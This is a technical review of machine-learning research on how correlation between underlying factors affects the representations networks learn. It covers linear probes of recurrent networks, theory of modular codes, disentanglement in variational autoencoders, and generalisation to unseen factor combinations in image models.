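Each trial starts with two factors, x1 and x2, which in the standard version are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. They might represent the amounts of food and water an animal expects from a choice. At each of 20 time steps, the simulation adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both factors. It then passes them through an encoder, a small neural network with fixed random weights, which outputs 40 nonlinear mixtures of the two.

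A recurrent network with 64 units receives these values one step at a time, so it can accumulate evidence over the trial. At the end it outputs answers to 24 yes-or-no questions at once. Each question is whether the true point lies on a given side of a straight line through the centre of the square. For example, one question is whether x1 is positive, and another is whether x1 exceeds x2.

The trained networks answered about 95% of the questions correctly, which is close to the best possible. Even a perfect average of the 20 measurements has an error with a standard deviation of 0.045 in each factor. This error alone puts 4% to 5% of points on the wrong side of a line through the centre.

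The researchers then froze each network and fitted a linear probe to predict x1 and x2 from its activity at the end of the trial. They divided the square into four quadrants, fitted the probe on three and tested it on the fourth. With uncorrelated factors, the median R² was 0.96 on held-out quadrants and 0.97 when the probe's fitting data included all four. A perfect average of the measurements would give an R² of 0.976.

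Any three quadrants contain the full range of each factor, so the fourth tests generalisation to new combinations of familiar values. When the training factors are uncorrelated, these combinations are new only to the probe, because the network was trained on the whole square. When the factors are strongly correlated, the network was also trained on few examples from the mixed-sign quadrants, where one factor is positive and the other negative.

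### How yes-or-no answers can locate a point

Yes-or-no answers may seem too coarse to determine two continuous values. But an optimal network reports how probable each answer is, and Vafidis and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine both factors. Suppose that, after t steps with noise σ, the average measurement lies a distance k beyond a line. The optimal probability that the true point is on that side is

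Φ(k√t/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Anyone who knows the probability can therefore calculate k.

For example, a probability of 84% that x1 is positive means the average measurement of x1 is 0.045. A probability of 98% that x1 exceeds x2 puts the average 0.089 from the diagonal, so x2 must be about −0.08. Two lines are enough to determine two factors if they are not parallel. In general, there must be at least as many questions as factors, and their lines or planes must face in enough different directions. If the network's output function is S-shaped, the estimate of the two factors is approximately a linear function of the network's activity, so a linear probe can recover it.

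The argument depends on noise, because without it every optimal probability would be 0 or 1 and would carry no information about distance. This matches the experiments, in which networks trained without input noise did not develop a two-dimensional internal map of the factors. Networks trained with extra noise had better probe scores, even though they answered fewer questions correctly during training.

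The proof assumes no prior knowledge of x1 and x2. If the factors are correlated, an optimal network should use the correlation to shrink its estimate of their difference, as the best linear predictor does with noisy inputs. For Gaussian factors, the argument still works with this change. The probabilities now determine the shrunken estimates of the sum and the difference, and one can undo the shrinkage at every ρ below 1 because it is incomplete. At ρ = 1, the best estimate of the difference is always zero, so an optimal network can discard the measured difference.

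### Why performance holds up to ρ = 0.97

Vafidis and colleagues write that strong correlation makes parts of the square "virtually invisible" to the network, and they were surprised that this had so little effect on the uniform test. They present the result as a curve without giving its values in the text, and they do not say how they sampled factors with a given correlation. The phrase "virtually invisible" suggests a band or a Gaussian cloud rather than a mixture with points scattered over the whole square. They single out only ρ = 0.97 and ρ = 1 in the text, so it is unclear where between them the decline begins.

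Noise fills in much of the input area that correlation between the factors would otherwise leave empty. If each factor keeps its variance of 1/12, the two noisy encoder inputs at any one step have a correlation of only 0.66 when ρ = 0.97 and 0.68 when ρ = 1. The network can therefore learn to interpret single measurements well away from the diagonal at any ρ. However, its accumulated evidence stays much closer to the diagonal, so the uniform test still requires it to combine measurements in ways that are rare in training.

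At ρ = 1, the labels change much more than the inputs do. All the true points lie on the diagonal, and every line through the centre, except the diagonal itself, divides them at the same place. The 24 tasks therefore have the same labels, apart from some swaps of yes and no, and in effect become one task that depends only on whether the sum of the factors is positive.

At any lower correlation, some questions still have different answers. For Gaussian factors, the table shows how often the answer to a question differs from the answer to "is x1 + x2 positive?" If the 24 lines are evenly spaced, neighbouring lines are 7.5° apart.

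| ρ | Is x1 positive? | Line 7.5° from the diagonal | Is x1 greater than x2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 0.97 | 4% | 24% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.7% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | no valid answer |

A question whose line runs along or near the diagonal forces the network to keep track of the difference between the factors. For example, the answer to "is x1 greater than x2?" is yes and no equally often, however small the typical difference. The pressure to track the difference would be much weaker if the network had to estimate x1 and x2 under a squared-error loss, because the direction of their difference contains only 1.5% of the factors' variance at ρ = 0.97.

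Noise limits how well any network can answer that question. With Gaussian factors and 20 measurements, the best possible accuracy is 95% at ρ = 0, 77% at 0.97, 68% at 0.99 and 56% at 0.999. A network that ignores the difference would score 50%, so representing it improves accuracy by up to 27 percentage points at ρ = 0.97 but by at most 6 at 0.999. A real network may therefore stop representing the difference somewhat before ρ reaches 1, even though an ideal one would not.

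Other experiments by Vafidis and colleagues also suggest that training on multiple tasks matters. With uncorrelated factors, probe scores were poor when there were fewer tasks than factors and rose once there were at least as many tasks as factors. In another experiment, a cue indicated which of two questions the network should answer on each trial. The network learned a separate one-dimensional solution for each question, and its activity did not contain both factors in a form that could support new tasks.

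A more direct test would keep ρ at 0.97 but use only questions whose lines cross the diagonal at a large angle. The answers to these questions would almost always agree, so if this explanation is right, the plateau should end much earlier.

### What a refitted probe measures

The usual procedure is to fit the probe on three quadrants and test it on the fourth. For the correlation experiment, Vafidis and colleagues say that they sampled the square uniformly "in test", but do not explicitly say which data they used to fit the probe. They probably used uniform samples for both, because correlated samples would leave the mixed-sign quadrants almost empty. With Gaussian factors at ρ = 0.97, only 8% of points fall in those two quadrants, and at ρ = 1 none do.

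The drop at ρ = 1 shows that the network no longer represents the difference between the factors well, provided the probe was fitted to uniform data. If the probe was fitted to correlated data, the score would drop whatever the network represents, because no probe can learn to separate factors that are identical in its fitting data. The plateau is easier to interpret, since in either case a high score at ρ = 0.97 means that the network's activity still contains both factors in approximately linear form.

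Even so, the network's own answers may be wrong. An ideal observer would average the 20 measurements and make the best estimates for Gaussian factors with a given training correlation. The table compares how accurate these estimates are on uncorrelated test inputs with how accurate a linear probe is when fitted to the same estimates on uncorrelated data.

| Training ρ | Variance explained by the original estimates | Variance explained by a refitted probe |
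|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.8 | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.97 | 88.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.99 | 73.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.999 | 52.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The original estimates deteriorate over the range predicted by comparing 1 − ρ with the noise variance, whereas the refitted probe shows a perfect plateau followed by a sudden drop. At ρ = 0.97, the observer shrinks the difference to 56% of its measured size, and the probe scales it back up. The observer's yes-or-no answers get no such correction. Even with noiseless test measurements, the shrinkage would make the observer wrong about whether x1 is positive for about 9% of uncorrelated inputs.

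An actual network's probe score would not be perfectly flat. At ρ = 0.999, the observer shrinks the difference to 4% of its measured size, which reduces its variance to 0.16%. Small errors in a network's activity could hide a signal that weak, and a probe would amplify the errors along with the signal. The table gives an upper limit on what a refitted probe could recover, so it is consistent with the reported plateau but does not show that the plateau extends beyond 0.97.

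The average score can also hide where the probe fails. Suppose a network represents only the sum of the two factors. A probe fitted on three quadrants would still work fairly well on the fourth if both factors there have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, its mean squared error would be about 12 times as large, and it would do worse than always predicting zero. Separate scores for same-sign and opposite-sign quadrants would therefore be more informative about the drop at ρ = 1 than a median over all four.

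The experiment is also narrow, since it varies the correlation between only two factors and all the questions have straight boundaries. When the networks instead learned curved boundaries, along which the product of the factors is constant, the median R² on held-out quadrants was only 0.71, even with uncorrelated factors. With ten equally correlated factors there are nine minor directions, and the questions would have to provide a usable signal about each. Vafidis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks differ somewhat from standard machine-learning benchmarks and that not every problem separates neatly into factors.

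### Earlier networks with five factors

This kind of code can develop without recurrence. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, trained feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass. In their standard experiments, a separate network first scrambled five uncorrelated Gaussian factors into a sparse code with an effective dimension of nearly 200, in which about 4% of the units were active for any one input.

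The main network then learned a number of yes-or-no tasks, each defined by a random flat boundary in the five-dimensional factor space. With one task, its internal activity collapsed onto a single dimension. The same collapse would be expected when perfect correlation makes 24 tasks equivalent to one. With two tasks, the activity reflected two combinations of the factors, and with ten it came close to a linear copy of all five. Johnston and Fusi conclude that the activity becomes fully "abstract", their term for a code that supports generalisation, when there are at least as many tasks as factors.

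They tested the code with two kinds of linear readout, each fitted on inputs from one half of the factor space and tested on the other half. One was a classifier for a new yes-or-no task, and the other was a regression that predicted the value of a factor. The regression test is stricter, because a small distortion of the code can change a predicted value without changing a yes-or-no classification. When applied directly to the scrambled inputs, both kinds of readout worked in the half where they were fitted and failed in the other, so the inputs alone did not guarantee success in the trained network.

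Vafidis and colleagues describe their probe as Johnston and Fusi's regression test, but the two tests divide the space differently. If the space is split at the midpoint of one factor, a readout of another factor has to work at values of the first that were absent from its fitting data. The readout must therefore extrapolate, while the quadrant test only requires it to recombine values it was fitted on. In both studies, the network itself was trained on the whole space when the factors were uncorrelated.

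Johnston and Fusi obtained similar results with images as inputs, with reinforcement learning, and when most of the tasks were unrelated to the factors, so the benefit of multiple tasks is less likely to depend on the particular networks or questions that Vafidis and colleagues used. The factors in the standard experiments were uncorrelated, so the results do not show how far correlation can increase before the benefit disappears.

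### When factors separate into different neurons

A linear probe can combine the activity of many units, so it can succeed even if no single unit represents one factor alone. In the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues, every active unit responded to both factors. The representation was therefore entangled at the level of single units, although a linear readout could separate the factors almost perfectly.

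Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, ask when a network will instead give each factor its own neurons, which they call a modular code. Their theorem concerns a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes the factors in its neurons' activity and then reconstructs them exactly. Like a biological neuron's firing rate, this activity cannot be negative. The network minimises the average squared activity plus a penalty on large weights.

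Consider a neuron that responds to w1s1 + w2s2, where s1 and s2 are the two factors with their means subtracted. To keep its activity from going below zero, the neuron must add a constant equal to the magnitude of the sum's lowest value in the data. If each factor had a separate neuron, each neuron would need its own constant. Mixing the factors in one neuron saves energy if the two terms never reach their lowest values together, because the neuron then needs a smaller constant.

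If we choose the sign of each factor so that its lowest value is no farther from the mean than its highest, the optimal code is modular exactly when

[min(w1s1 + w2s2)]² + 2w1w2Cov(s1, s2) > (w1 min s1)² + (w2 min s2)²

for every pair of nonzero weights. The left side reflects the cost of the mixed neuron and the right side that of the two separate neurons, after the terms they share cancel. The size of the weight penalty does not affect the result. The condition depends on the data only through the covariance and the most extreme points, so the distribution of points in the middle matters only through its effect on the mean and covariance.

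The condition always holds if the data include every combination of the factors' highest and lowest values. Two factors can therefore be strongly correlated and still end up in separate neurons. The condition can also hold without these extreme combinations if the data include points close enough to them.

### Two datasets with the same correlation

The corners can matter even when two datasets have the same correlation. For example, suppose both factors range from −1 to 1 and each dataset has 50 points at each of (−1, −1), (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). The first dataset also has one point at each of the missing corners, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and six more at the centre. The second instead has four points halfway between the centre and each of those corners. Both datasets have 258 points, with identical means, variances and covariance.

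| | With the corners | Without the corners |
|---|---|---|
| Points off the diagonal | one at (1, −1), one at (−1, 1) | four at (0.5, −0.5), four at (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Correlation ρ | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Lowest value of s1 − s2 | −2 | −1 |
| Mean squared activity of one neuron for s1 − s2 | 4.03 | 1.03 |
| Mean squared activity of two separate neurons | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Cheaper option | separate | mixed |

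The mixed neuron's penalty is 0.03 from its variation plus the square of its constant, and that constant is 2 with the corners and 1 without them. Each separate neuron's penalty is 0.49 from variation plus 1 from its constant in both datasets. Removing the two corner points, out of 258, therefore changes which code is optimal. For a linear regression with a linear target, the two datasets would be nearly equivalent, like the band and the mixture.

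The example also suggests how a missing corner could harm generalisation. In the dataset without corners, the mixed neuron's activity reaches zero at (−0.5, 0.5). If its activity stays at zero when its input falls further, as in the rectified units of many networks, the neuron responds identically to that point and the corner (−1, 1). Other neurons may still distinguish the two, but a readout that relies on this one would underestimate the difference between the factors at the corner.

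### Networks with missing or thinned corners

Dorrell and colleagues first tested the theorem on linear autoencoders, where removing a single critical data point changed the optimal code from modular to mixed. The theorem correctly predicted which of many generated datasets would produce modular codes, while a general measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

The researchers then trained nonlinear networks, to which the theorem does not strictly apply. In one task, each image had a single lit pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions contained it and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. The researchers made the two factors dependent by removing corners from the set of combinations, introducing correlation while keeping every corner, or removing combinations along the diagonal.

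Removing corners reduced modularity far more than the other changes did at the same level of mutual information between the factors. The pattern was the same in a nonlinear autoencoder that received the factors directly and in one trained on realistic images. In the pixel task, the network did not separate the two factors without penalties on activity and weights, even when the factors were independent.

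If size and position are correlated, a neuron that represents only size also predicts position. Dorrell and colleagues therefore measured modularity by how much each neuron's activity reveals about one factor when the others are already known. They also show that leaving out a correlated factor can make neurons that represent only one factor appear mixed.

Another experiment gave a result similar to the plateau and drop that Vafidis and colleagues found. A linear recurrent network tracked its own position and its displacement from a reward as it moved through simulated rooms. The reward was at a random place in some rooms and at one of two fixed places in the rest. The network kept position and reward in separate neurons as the share of rooms with fixed rewards rose, and mixed them in the same neurons only when every room had fixed rewards. Until then, the rooms with random rewards made every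 combination of position and displacement possible, as the scattered points do in the mixture example.

The researchers trained nonlinear recurrent networks to imitate the activity of other recurrent networks, which let them control how the imitated values varied together. Modularity survived when the corners stayed in place, broke down when they were missing, and broke down more gradually as they became sparse.

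The theorem does not predict this gradual decline because it requires every data point, however rare, to be reconstructed exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade some accuracy for lower energy use, it ignored points with very low probability. So two corner points out of 258 are enough to change the optimal code in the exact theory, but may be too few to change what a trained network learns.

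## Image models trained on correlated factors

In the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues, every active unit mixed both factors, yet a linear probe could still separate the factors. Image models have a harder task because they must infer the factors from thousands of pixels, often without labels. Experiments show that correlation makes these models mix factors, and that the mixing increases gradually as the correlation rises. However, mixing poorly predicts whether a model will fail on new combinations of factors.

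### Autoencoders and correlated pairs

An image autoencoder has an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent dimensions, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also penalises codes whose distribution differs from a fixed prior, normally one in which all dimensions are independent. A code is disentangled if each factor has its own dimension.

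Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 of these models, each with ten latent dimensions. They trained 2,880 without labels, using six VAE variants, six settings of each and five random seeds, and the other 1,380 on pairs of images. In each dataset, they correlated one pair of factors using the Gaussian ridge described earlier, with widths σ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and infinity, and sampled the other factors uniformly.

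They measured entanglement by training decision trees to predict each factor from the latent dimensions and recording how much each prediction relied on each dimension. Two factors are linked if they rely on the same dimension. A pair's entanglement score is the highest threshold at which the two factors stay linked when all links weaker than the threshold are deleted. Each entry in the table is an average over 180 models. The values of ρ follow from the sampling formula if we treat the factors as continuous.

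| Width σ | Approximate ρ | Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Shapes3D contains rendered scenes of one object in a room, and dSprites contains flat shapes. On Shapes3D, even the weakest correlation raises the score, which keeps rising as the correlation strengthens. The effect is much smaller on the other two datasets, where the score at σ = 0.2 is only 0.04 above that of a typical uncorrelated pair. An alternative score based on mutual information rises more clearly on dSprites, from 0.14 to 0.34, so the size of the effect depends on the measure as well as the dataset.

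In the Shapes3D models trained on strongly correlated data, varying one latent dimension changed size and angle together, along the ridge, and varying another changed them in the minor direction. These are the two directions that govern the error of a linear model with correlated inputs.

### Why an independent prior favours mixing

Träuble and colleagues also prove that a model of this kind cannot match correlated data perfectly while staying disentangled. If each latent dimension controls exactly one factor, the generated images have independent factors, because the prior makes the dimensions independent. The model would, for example, generate tall people with small feet far more often than they occur in the data.

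The proof measures this mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average log-likelihood that a model assigns to the data equals a constant minus the divergence between the true distribution of images and the model's. If the model renders images from factors correctly, that divergence equals the one between the true distribution of the factors and the distribution implied by the model. A disentangled model implies a product of separate distributions, which a correlated distribution cannot equal, so the divergence is above zero, while an entangled model can reduce it to zero.

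If two Gaussian factors have equal variances and correlation ρ, their sum and difference are independent, so a code that stores these, suitably rescaled, matches the prior exactly. A code that stores the factors separately loses at least −½ ln(1 − ρ²) in average log-likelihood per image, which gives the model an incentive to mix them. This minimum loss is 0.01 at ρ = 0.16, 0.09 at ρ = 0.40, 0.45 at ρ = 0.77 and 1.41 at ρ = 0.97. It is negligible at weak correlations, where the VAEs did largely separate the factors, and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

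The theorem assumes a fixed, independent prior, so the penalty would not apply to a model whose prior could be correlated. The theorem concerns how well a model matches its training distribution and does not predict what the model does with an unusual image. The VAE variants in the experiment include extra terms designed to encourage disentanglement, but these were too weak to prevent entanglement when correlations were strong.

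### Entangled codes that generalise

Träuble and colleagues tested how an entangled model handles unfamiliar combinations of factors. They used the Shapes3D model with the best overall disentanglement score among the 180 trained at σ = 0.2. This model had separated every factor except size and viewing angle. It correctly reconstructed six images whose combinations of size and angle had effectively zero probability in training, such as a large object at a small angle.

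The latent codes suggest why. On the training images, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid in the two entangled dimensions, and the codes of the unfamiliar images fell roughly where those lines would continue. The model had therefore rotated the two factors without losing information about either, and the decoder could still use codes from outside the trained region.

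This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers judged a handful of reconstructions by eye and did not report an average error on unfamiliar combinations. They focused on the best of 180 models, although plots of four others show similar grids. The sampling formula also made the unfamiliar combinations extremely rare, but not impossible.

### Disentangled codes that fail

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes models that failed on new combinations of factors despite having almost perfectly disentangled codes. Each model received two images and an instruction to replace one property of the first image with that of the second. It had to generate the result and reconstruct both inputs. This task strongly encourages a model to represent each factor in a separate dimension.

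The researchers then removed whole ranges of combinations from the training data. In dSprites, for example, they removed every square in the right half of the image but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The table gives reconstruction losses from *Supplementary Material for Lost in Latent Space*. The circle models used a different loss from the others, so it is best to compare losses only within a row. Where the supplement reports two comparable models, the table shows the one with the higher disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect.

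| Combinations removed from training | Loss on training images | Loss on removed combinations | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares on the right (dSprites) | 2.0 | 45 | 0.98 |
| Blue and purple pills (Shapes3D) | 5.9 | 214 | 1.00 |
| Cylinders in half of the arm's positions (MPI3D) | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| Some floor colours with some wall colours (Shapes3D) | 5.1 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| Cylinders and spheres with a salmon background (MPI3D) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.97 |
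| Circles in the middle of the image | 116 | 158 | 0.78 |
| Circles in the top right corner | 114 | 4,313 | 0.84 |

When a model failed, it usually kept the position or colour and changed the shape. A square on the right might come out as an ellipse in the correct place. The error began in the encoder, which gave the unfamiliar image a code close to those of familiar combinations. Montero and colleagues confirmed this by training encoders without a decoder to output the true factor values. These encoders made the same kind of mistake, as did encoders retrained with a fixed decoder that had already learned from the full dataset.

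Montero and colleagues attribute the successes to the two factors affecting different pixels. Floor colour and wall colour affect separate parts of the image, so a model can learn each from its own pixels. Shape and position jointly determine which pixels the object covers, so the model has to learn how they interact. The coverage required by the theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues also depends on how factors combine, and is lower for addition than for occlusion.

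This explanation fits most of the table, but the floor-and-wall result depended on the model. In a slightly less disentangled version, the loss rose from 5.9 to 32.9 on the removed colours. The circle experiments suggest that the location of the gap also matters. Horizontal and vertical position interact in the same way wherever the circle is, yet the model did fairly well on a gap in the middle and failed badly on a missing corner. Training examples surround a gap in the middle but border a missing corner on only two sides. Correlation leaves corners empty, so the corner result is more relevant here.

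The results of Träuble and colleagues and Montero and colleagues do not directly contradict each other. In the Träuble experiment, the main pair of factors was ordered and the training data thinned out gradually away from the line of correlation, so a model could learn a trend and continue it. In most of the Montero failures, one factor was shape, which has no natural order, and the training data ended abruptly. The two groups also judged success differently: Träuble and colleagues inspected a few images, while Montero and colleagues measured the loss on every removed combination.

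Together they show that disentanglement on the training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for recombination. A disentanglement score describes how the encoder arranges images it already encodes correctly, and an encoder can arrange these perfectly but still encode an unfamiliar image incorrectly. A code's structure can still indicate how well a model handles new combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* scores how closely a model's code resembles a sum of one vector per concept. Models with higher scores were more accurate on new combinations, whether training covered 0.1% of the combinations or 99.9%.

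### Occluded digits

A model trained on correlated factors can fail when the correlation changes, even if every factor is labelled. Funke and colleagues trained a classifier to identify both digits in pairs of handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8. They varied how often the two digits matched and covered parts of the images with grey patches. Ordinary supervised training did well with little occlusion. With more occlusion and a strong training correlation, accuracy fell when the correlation changed in the test.

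When a digit is partly occluded, a correlation learned in training can outweigh the visible evidence. Suppose the left digit is clearly a 3, and the visible pixels of the right digit make it four times as likely to be an 8 as a 3. At ρ = 0.8, 90% of training pairs match, so the left digit alone makes a 3 nine times as likely as an 8. Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 4 for a 3, which is the best answer for the training distribution. If the digits are uncorrelated in the test, that answer is wrong 80% of the time.

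In general, a clearly visible neighbour outweighs a digit's own pixels in the prediction when (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) exceeds the odds given by those pixels. This ratio is 9 at ρ = 0.8, 66 at 0.97 and 1,999 at 0.999. If the pixels favour the correct digit by 1,000 to 1, the neighbour cannot outweigh them until ρ is about 0.998. Heavily covered digits should therefore cause errors at moderate correlations, and lightly covered ones only when ρ is close to 1. As ρ rises, accuracy would fall steadily on a dataset containing both kinds, but would stay level and then drop late on one with only clear digits. Noise in the inputs has the same effect in a linear model.

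### Faces and conditional independence

Funke and colleagues then used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as sex and smiling. They selected images so that most men were smiling and most women were not, with correlations of up to 0.8. They compared ordinary supervised training with two methods that divide the encoder's output into one part for each attribute.

One of these methods makes the two parts independent. If the attributes are correlated, at least one part must then lose information about its attribute, because two parts that each identify their attribute perfectly would be as dependent as the attributes are.

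The other method requires the parts of an image's code to be independent only among images with the same value of an attribute. Among smiling people, for example, the part that encodes the smile should give no information about the part that encodes sex. To enforce this, the method shuffles one part of the code between images that share a value and trains a second network to tell shuffled codes from real ones, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

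The table gives the share of incorrect predictions for models trained at a correlation of 0.8.

| Group | Supervised training | Independent parts | Conditionally independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smiling women (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Smiling men (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Smiling women (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Non-smiling men (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

These errors were measured on validation images with the same 0.8 correlation as the training images, so the 49% error does not depend on a shift between training and test. On CelebA's natural mix of images, the error for non-smiling men was 51% with supervised training and 29% with conditional independence. The two sets of figures are similar because changing the correlation changes the size of each group much more than the images within it.

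Whether conditional independence improves on supervised training depends on how much the rare groups count. If all four groups count equally, as in a uniform test, the average errors in the table are 23% for supervised training, 22% for independent parts and 16% for conditionally independent parts. If the common groups make up 90% of the images, as they would at ρ = 0.8 with both attributes balanced, the averages are 8%, 25% and 10%, respectively. Compared with supervised training, conditional independence therefore raises the average error by about two points on data like the training set and lowers it by about seven on the uniform test.

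Disentanglement and accuracy on rare groups tended to rise together, but not always. In separate CelebA models with one latent dimension per attribute, a standard disentanglement score was 0.46 for supervised training, 0.60 for independent parts and 0.81 for conditionally independent parts. The equally weighted errors were almost the same for the first two methods, despite their different disentanglement scores.

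### What the remedies need to know

Four remedies have experimental support, and they require different knowledge of the factors.

| Remedy | What it must know | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the code after training | Both correlated factors' values for about 100 images | Entanglement score on Shapes3D falls from 0.38 to 0.17 |
| Training on paired images | That the two images differ in one factor, but not which | Often perfect disentanglement |
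| Conditional independence | Discrete attribute labels, and which correlations to ignore | Error for non-smiling men falls from 49% to 25% |
| Factorised support | That every pair of factor values is possible | Disentanglement on Shapes3D rises from 38 to 64 out of 100 when one factor correlates with all the others |

Träuble and colleagues corrected a trained model by finding the two latent dimensions that mixed the factors and fitting a linear regression from them to the true values. A hundred labels are enough because the model has mostly rotated the factors, so the regression only has to rotate them back. A thousand labels lowered the score further, from 0.17 to 0.15, and ten thousand did not improve it any more. The correction fails if the mixture involves more than two dimensions or if a factor, such as colour, has no natural order. A small neural network did better in such cases. With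 1,000 labels, it lowered the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, and for colour and viewing angle from 0.25 to 0.20.

The labelled examples for that network came from an uncorrelated distribution, so they included combinations of factors that were almost absent from the original training data. Part of the benefit may come from this better coverage. Like a refitted linear probe, the correction does not fix the original encoder or decoder.

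Training on paired images can help a model disentangle correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues' method estimates which latent dimensions stayed the same between the two images and averages their values. If only size changes, a code that stores the sum and difference of size and angle changes in both dimensions, while a disentangled code changes in one. The averaging therefore favours the disentangled code. Models trained this way often reached a perfect score at every correlation tested.

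The pairs in the main version of this experiment preserved the correlation. When size changed, its new value came from the sizes that occur at that viewing angle in the training data. The change was usually very small at strong correlations and would disappear at ρ = 1, so this version cannot work there. Other versions drew the new value uniformly, which adds unfamiliar combinations. Träuble and colleagues suggest that neighbouring video frames could supply pairs in practice, but note that it may be impossible to vary a sensitive attribute such as sex while holding the rest of a person fixed.

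The conditional-independence method can work with incomplete labels. Funke and colleagues labelled as few as 5% of the CelebA images for each attribute, and the method still did better than the alternatives when the correlation changed. Deciding which correlations to ignore is harder, because some are real and useful. Their shuffling procedure works only for discrete attributes, so it does not apply directly to continuous factors such as size and position.

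Roth and colleagues' method needs no labels. For each pair of latent dimensions, it penalises the Hausdorff distance between the codes of a batch of images and the set of all recombinations of their values. If every combination of size and angle is possible, disentangled codes fill a square. Codes that store the sum and difference of size and angle fill a diamond, and the penalty discourages the empty corners this leaves in the surrounding square.

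This reasoning depends on the batch containing some unusual combinations. If all the images lie in a narrow band, the disentangled code fills only a diagonal strip, whereas the sum and difference of the factors fill something close to a rectangle, so the penalty could favour the entangled code. The experiments with correlated pairs used σ = 0.1 (ρ ≈ 0.94). Under the sampling formula, the density at the far corners is then about 10⁻²² of the density on the ridge, so those combinations were effectively absent.

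The penalty nevertheless improved the average disentanglement score. On Shapes3D, β-VAE, a standard VAE variant, scored 71 with uncorrelated factors, 72 with one correlated pair, 56 with two and 37 with three. With the penalty added, it scored 91, 81, 68 and 48, so correlation still lowered the score substantially. These scores average over all the factors, so some of the gain may come from factors that were never correlated. Träuble and colleagues warn that such averages can hide entanglement in a single pair. In their experiments, the standard scores showed no clear trend with correlation even as the two correlated factors became more entangled.

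Roth and colleagues also trained decision trees to predict the factors from the codes. Stronger training correlations made these predictions worse, and the penalty helped most when the training and test correlations differed greatly. But the trees learned from codes of test images, so this test has the same limitation as a refitted probe.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of these results come from small models. The CelebA encoder, for example, had three layers of 50 units. Later experiments test newer methods and larger vision models, but they rarely vary correlation as systematically.

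*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) presents a method that appears to tolerate correlation much better than the VAEs did. It trains a model to find parts of images that still give valid images when recombined under rules chosen in advance. The method does not require independent dimensions, so it does not penalise correlated ones. On Shapes3D with σ = 0.1, its disentanglement score was 0.84 with uncorrelated factors and between 0.80 and 0.81 with one, two or three correlated pairs. The test used only three random seeds, and the scores again average over all factors.

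In *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, Hu and Chen (2026) retested two of the older remedies when the labels did not capture all of the correlation. In one task, a network classified coloured digits as odd or even. Colour was correlated with parity and with the particular digit, so that among even digits an 8 might appear in one colour more often than a 2. The test set reversed these correlations.

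| Method | Coloured digits: odd or even | Dogs: working or pet breed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 79.2% | 55.6% |
| Conditional independence | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| Factorised support | 66.5% | 46.8% |
| Hu and Chen's method | 85.2% | 68.3% |

In the dog task, the correlated attribute was an indoor or outdoor background. Both older remedies did worse than ordinary supervised training. Hu and Chen trace the failure of conditional independence to the missing labels. The method is given only parity labels, so it tries to remove every other link between the digit and its colour. This requires discarding information about the digit's identity, which the network needs to determine parity. Their own method groups similar images within each class during training and requires independence only within those groups. The gap between 58.5% and 85.2% shows how much conditional independence depends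 on conditioning on the right factors.

Widely used pretrained models can also struggle with unusual combinations. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested an older version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on photographs of fruit. Accuracy fell from 81.0% on ordinary photographs to 51.3% on versions with altered colours. Adding descriptions of the fruit's attributes to the text prompts raised accuracy on the altered versions only to 55.1%. The correlation between fruit and colour in the training data is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not vary that correlation, so it cannot show how the drop in accuracy depends on ρ.

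Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, varied the correlation in the training data of a standard image classifier. They assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each class in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. The strength of association between class and setting, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly equalled p.

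On the original test images, where compression is a poor predictor of class, accuracy showed no noticeable loss at weak correlations and a growing loss at strong ones. When the test images had the same link between class and compression as the training images, accuracy rose with p. As in the linear model with noisy inputs, testing on the training distribution did not reveal the problem.

Missing combinations cannot explain this loss, because every class appears with every compression setting at any p below 1. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so at p = 0.8 each class would still have around 12 images in each setting not assigned to it. The network relied on compression because it was an easy and usually correct cue, even though the training data contained counterexamples.

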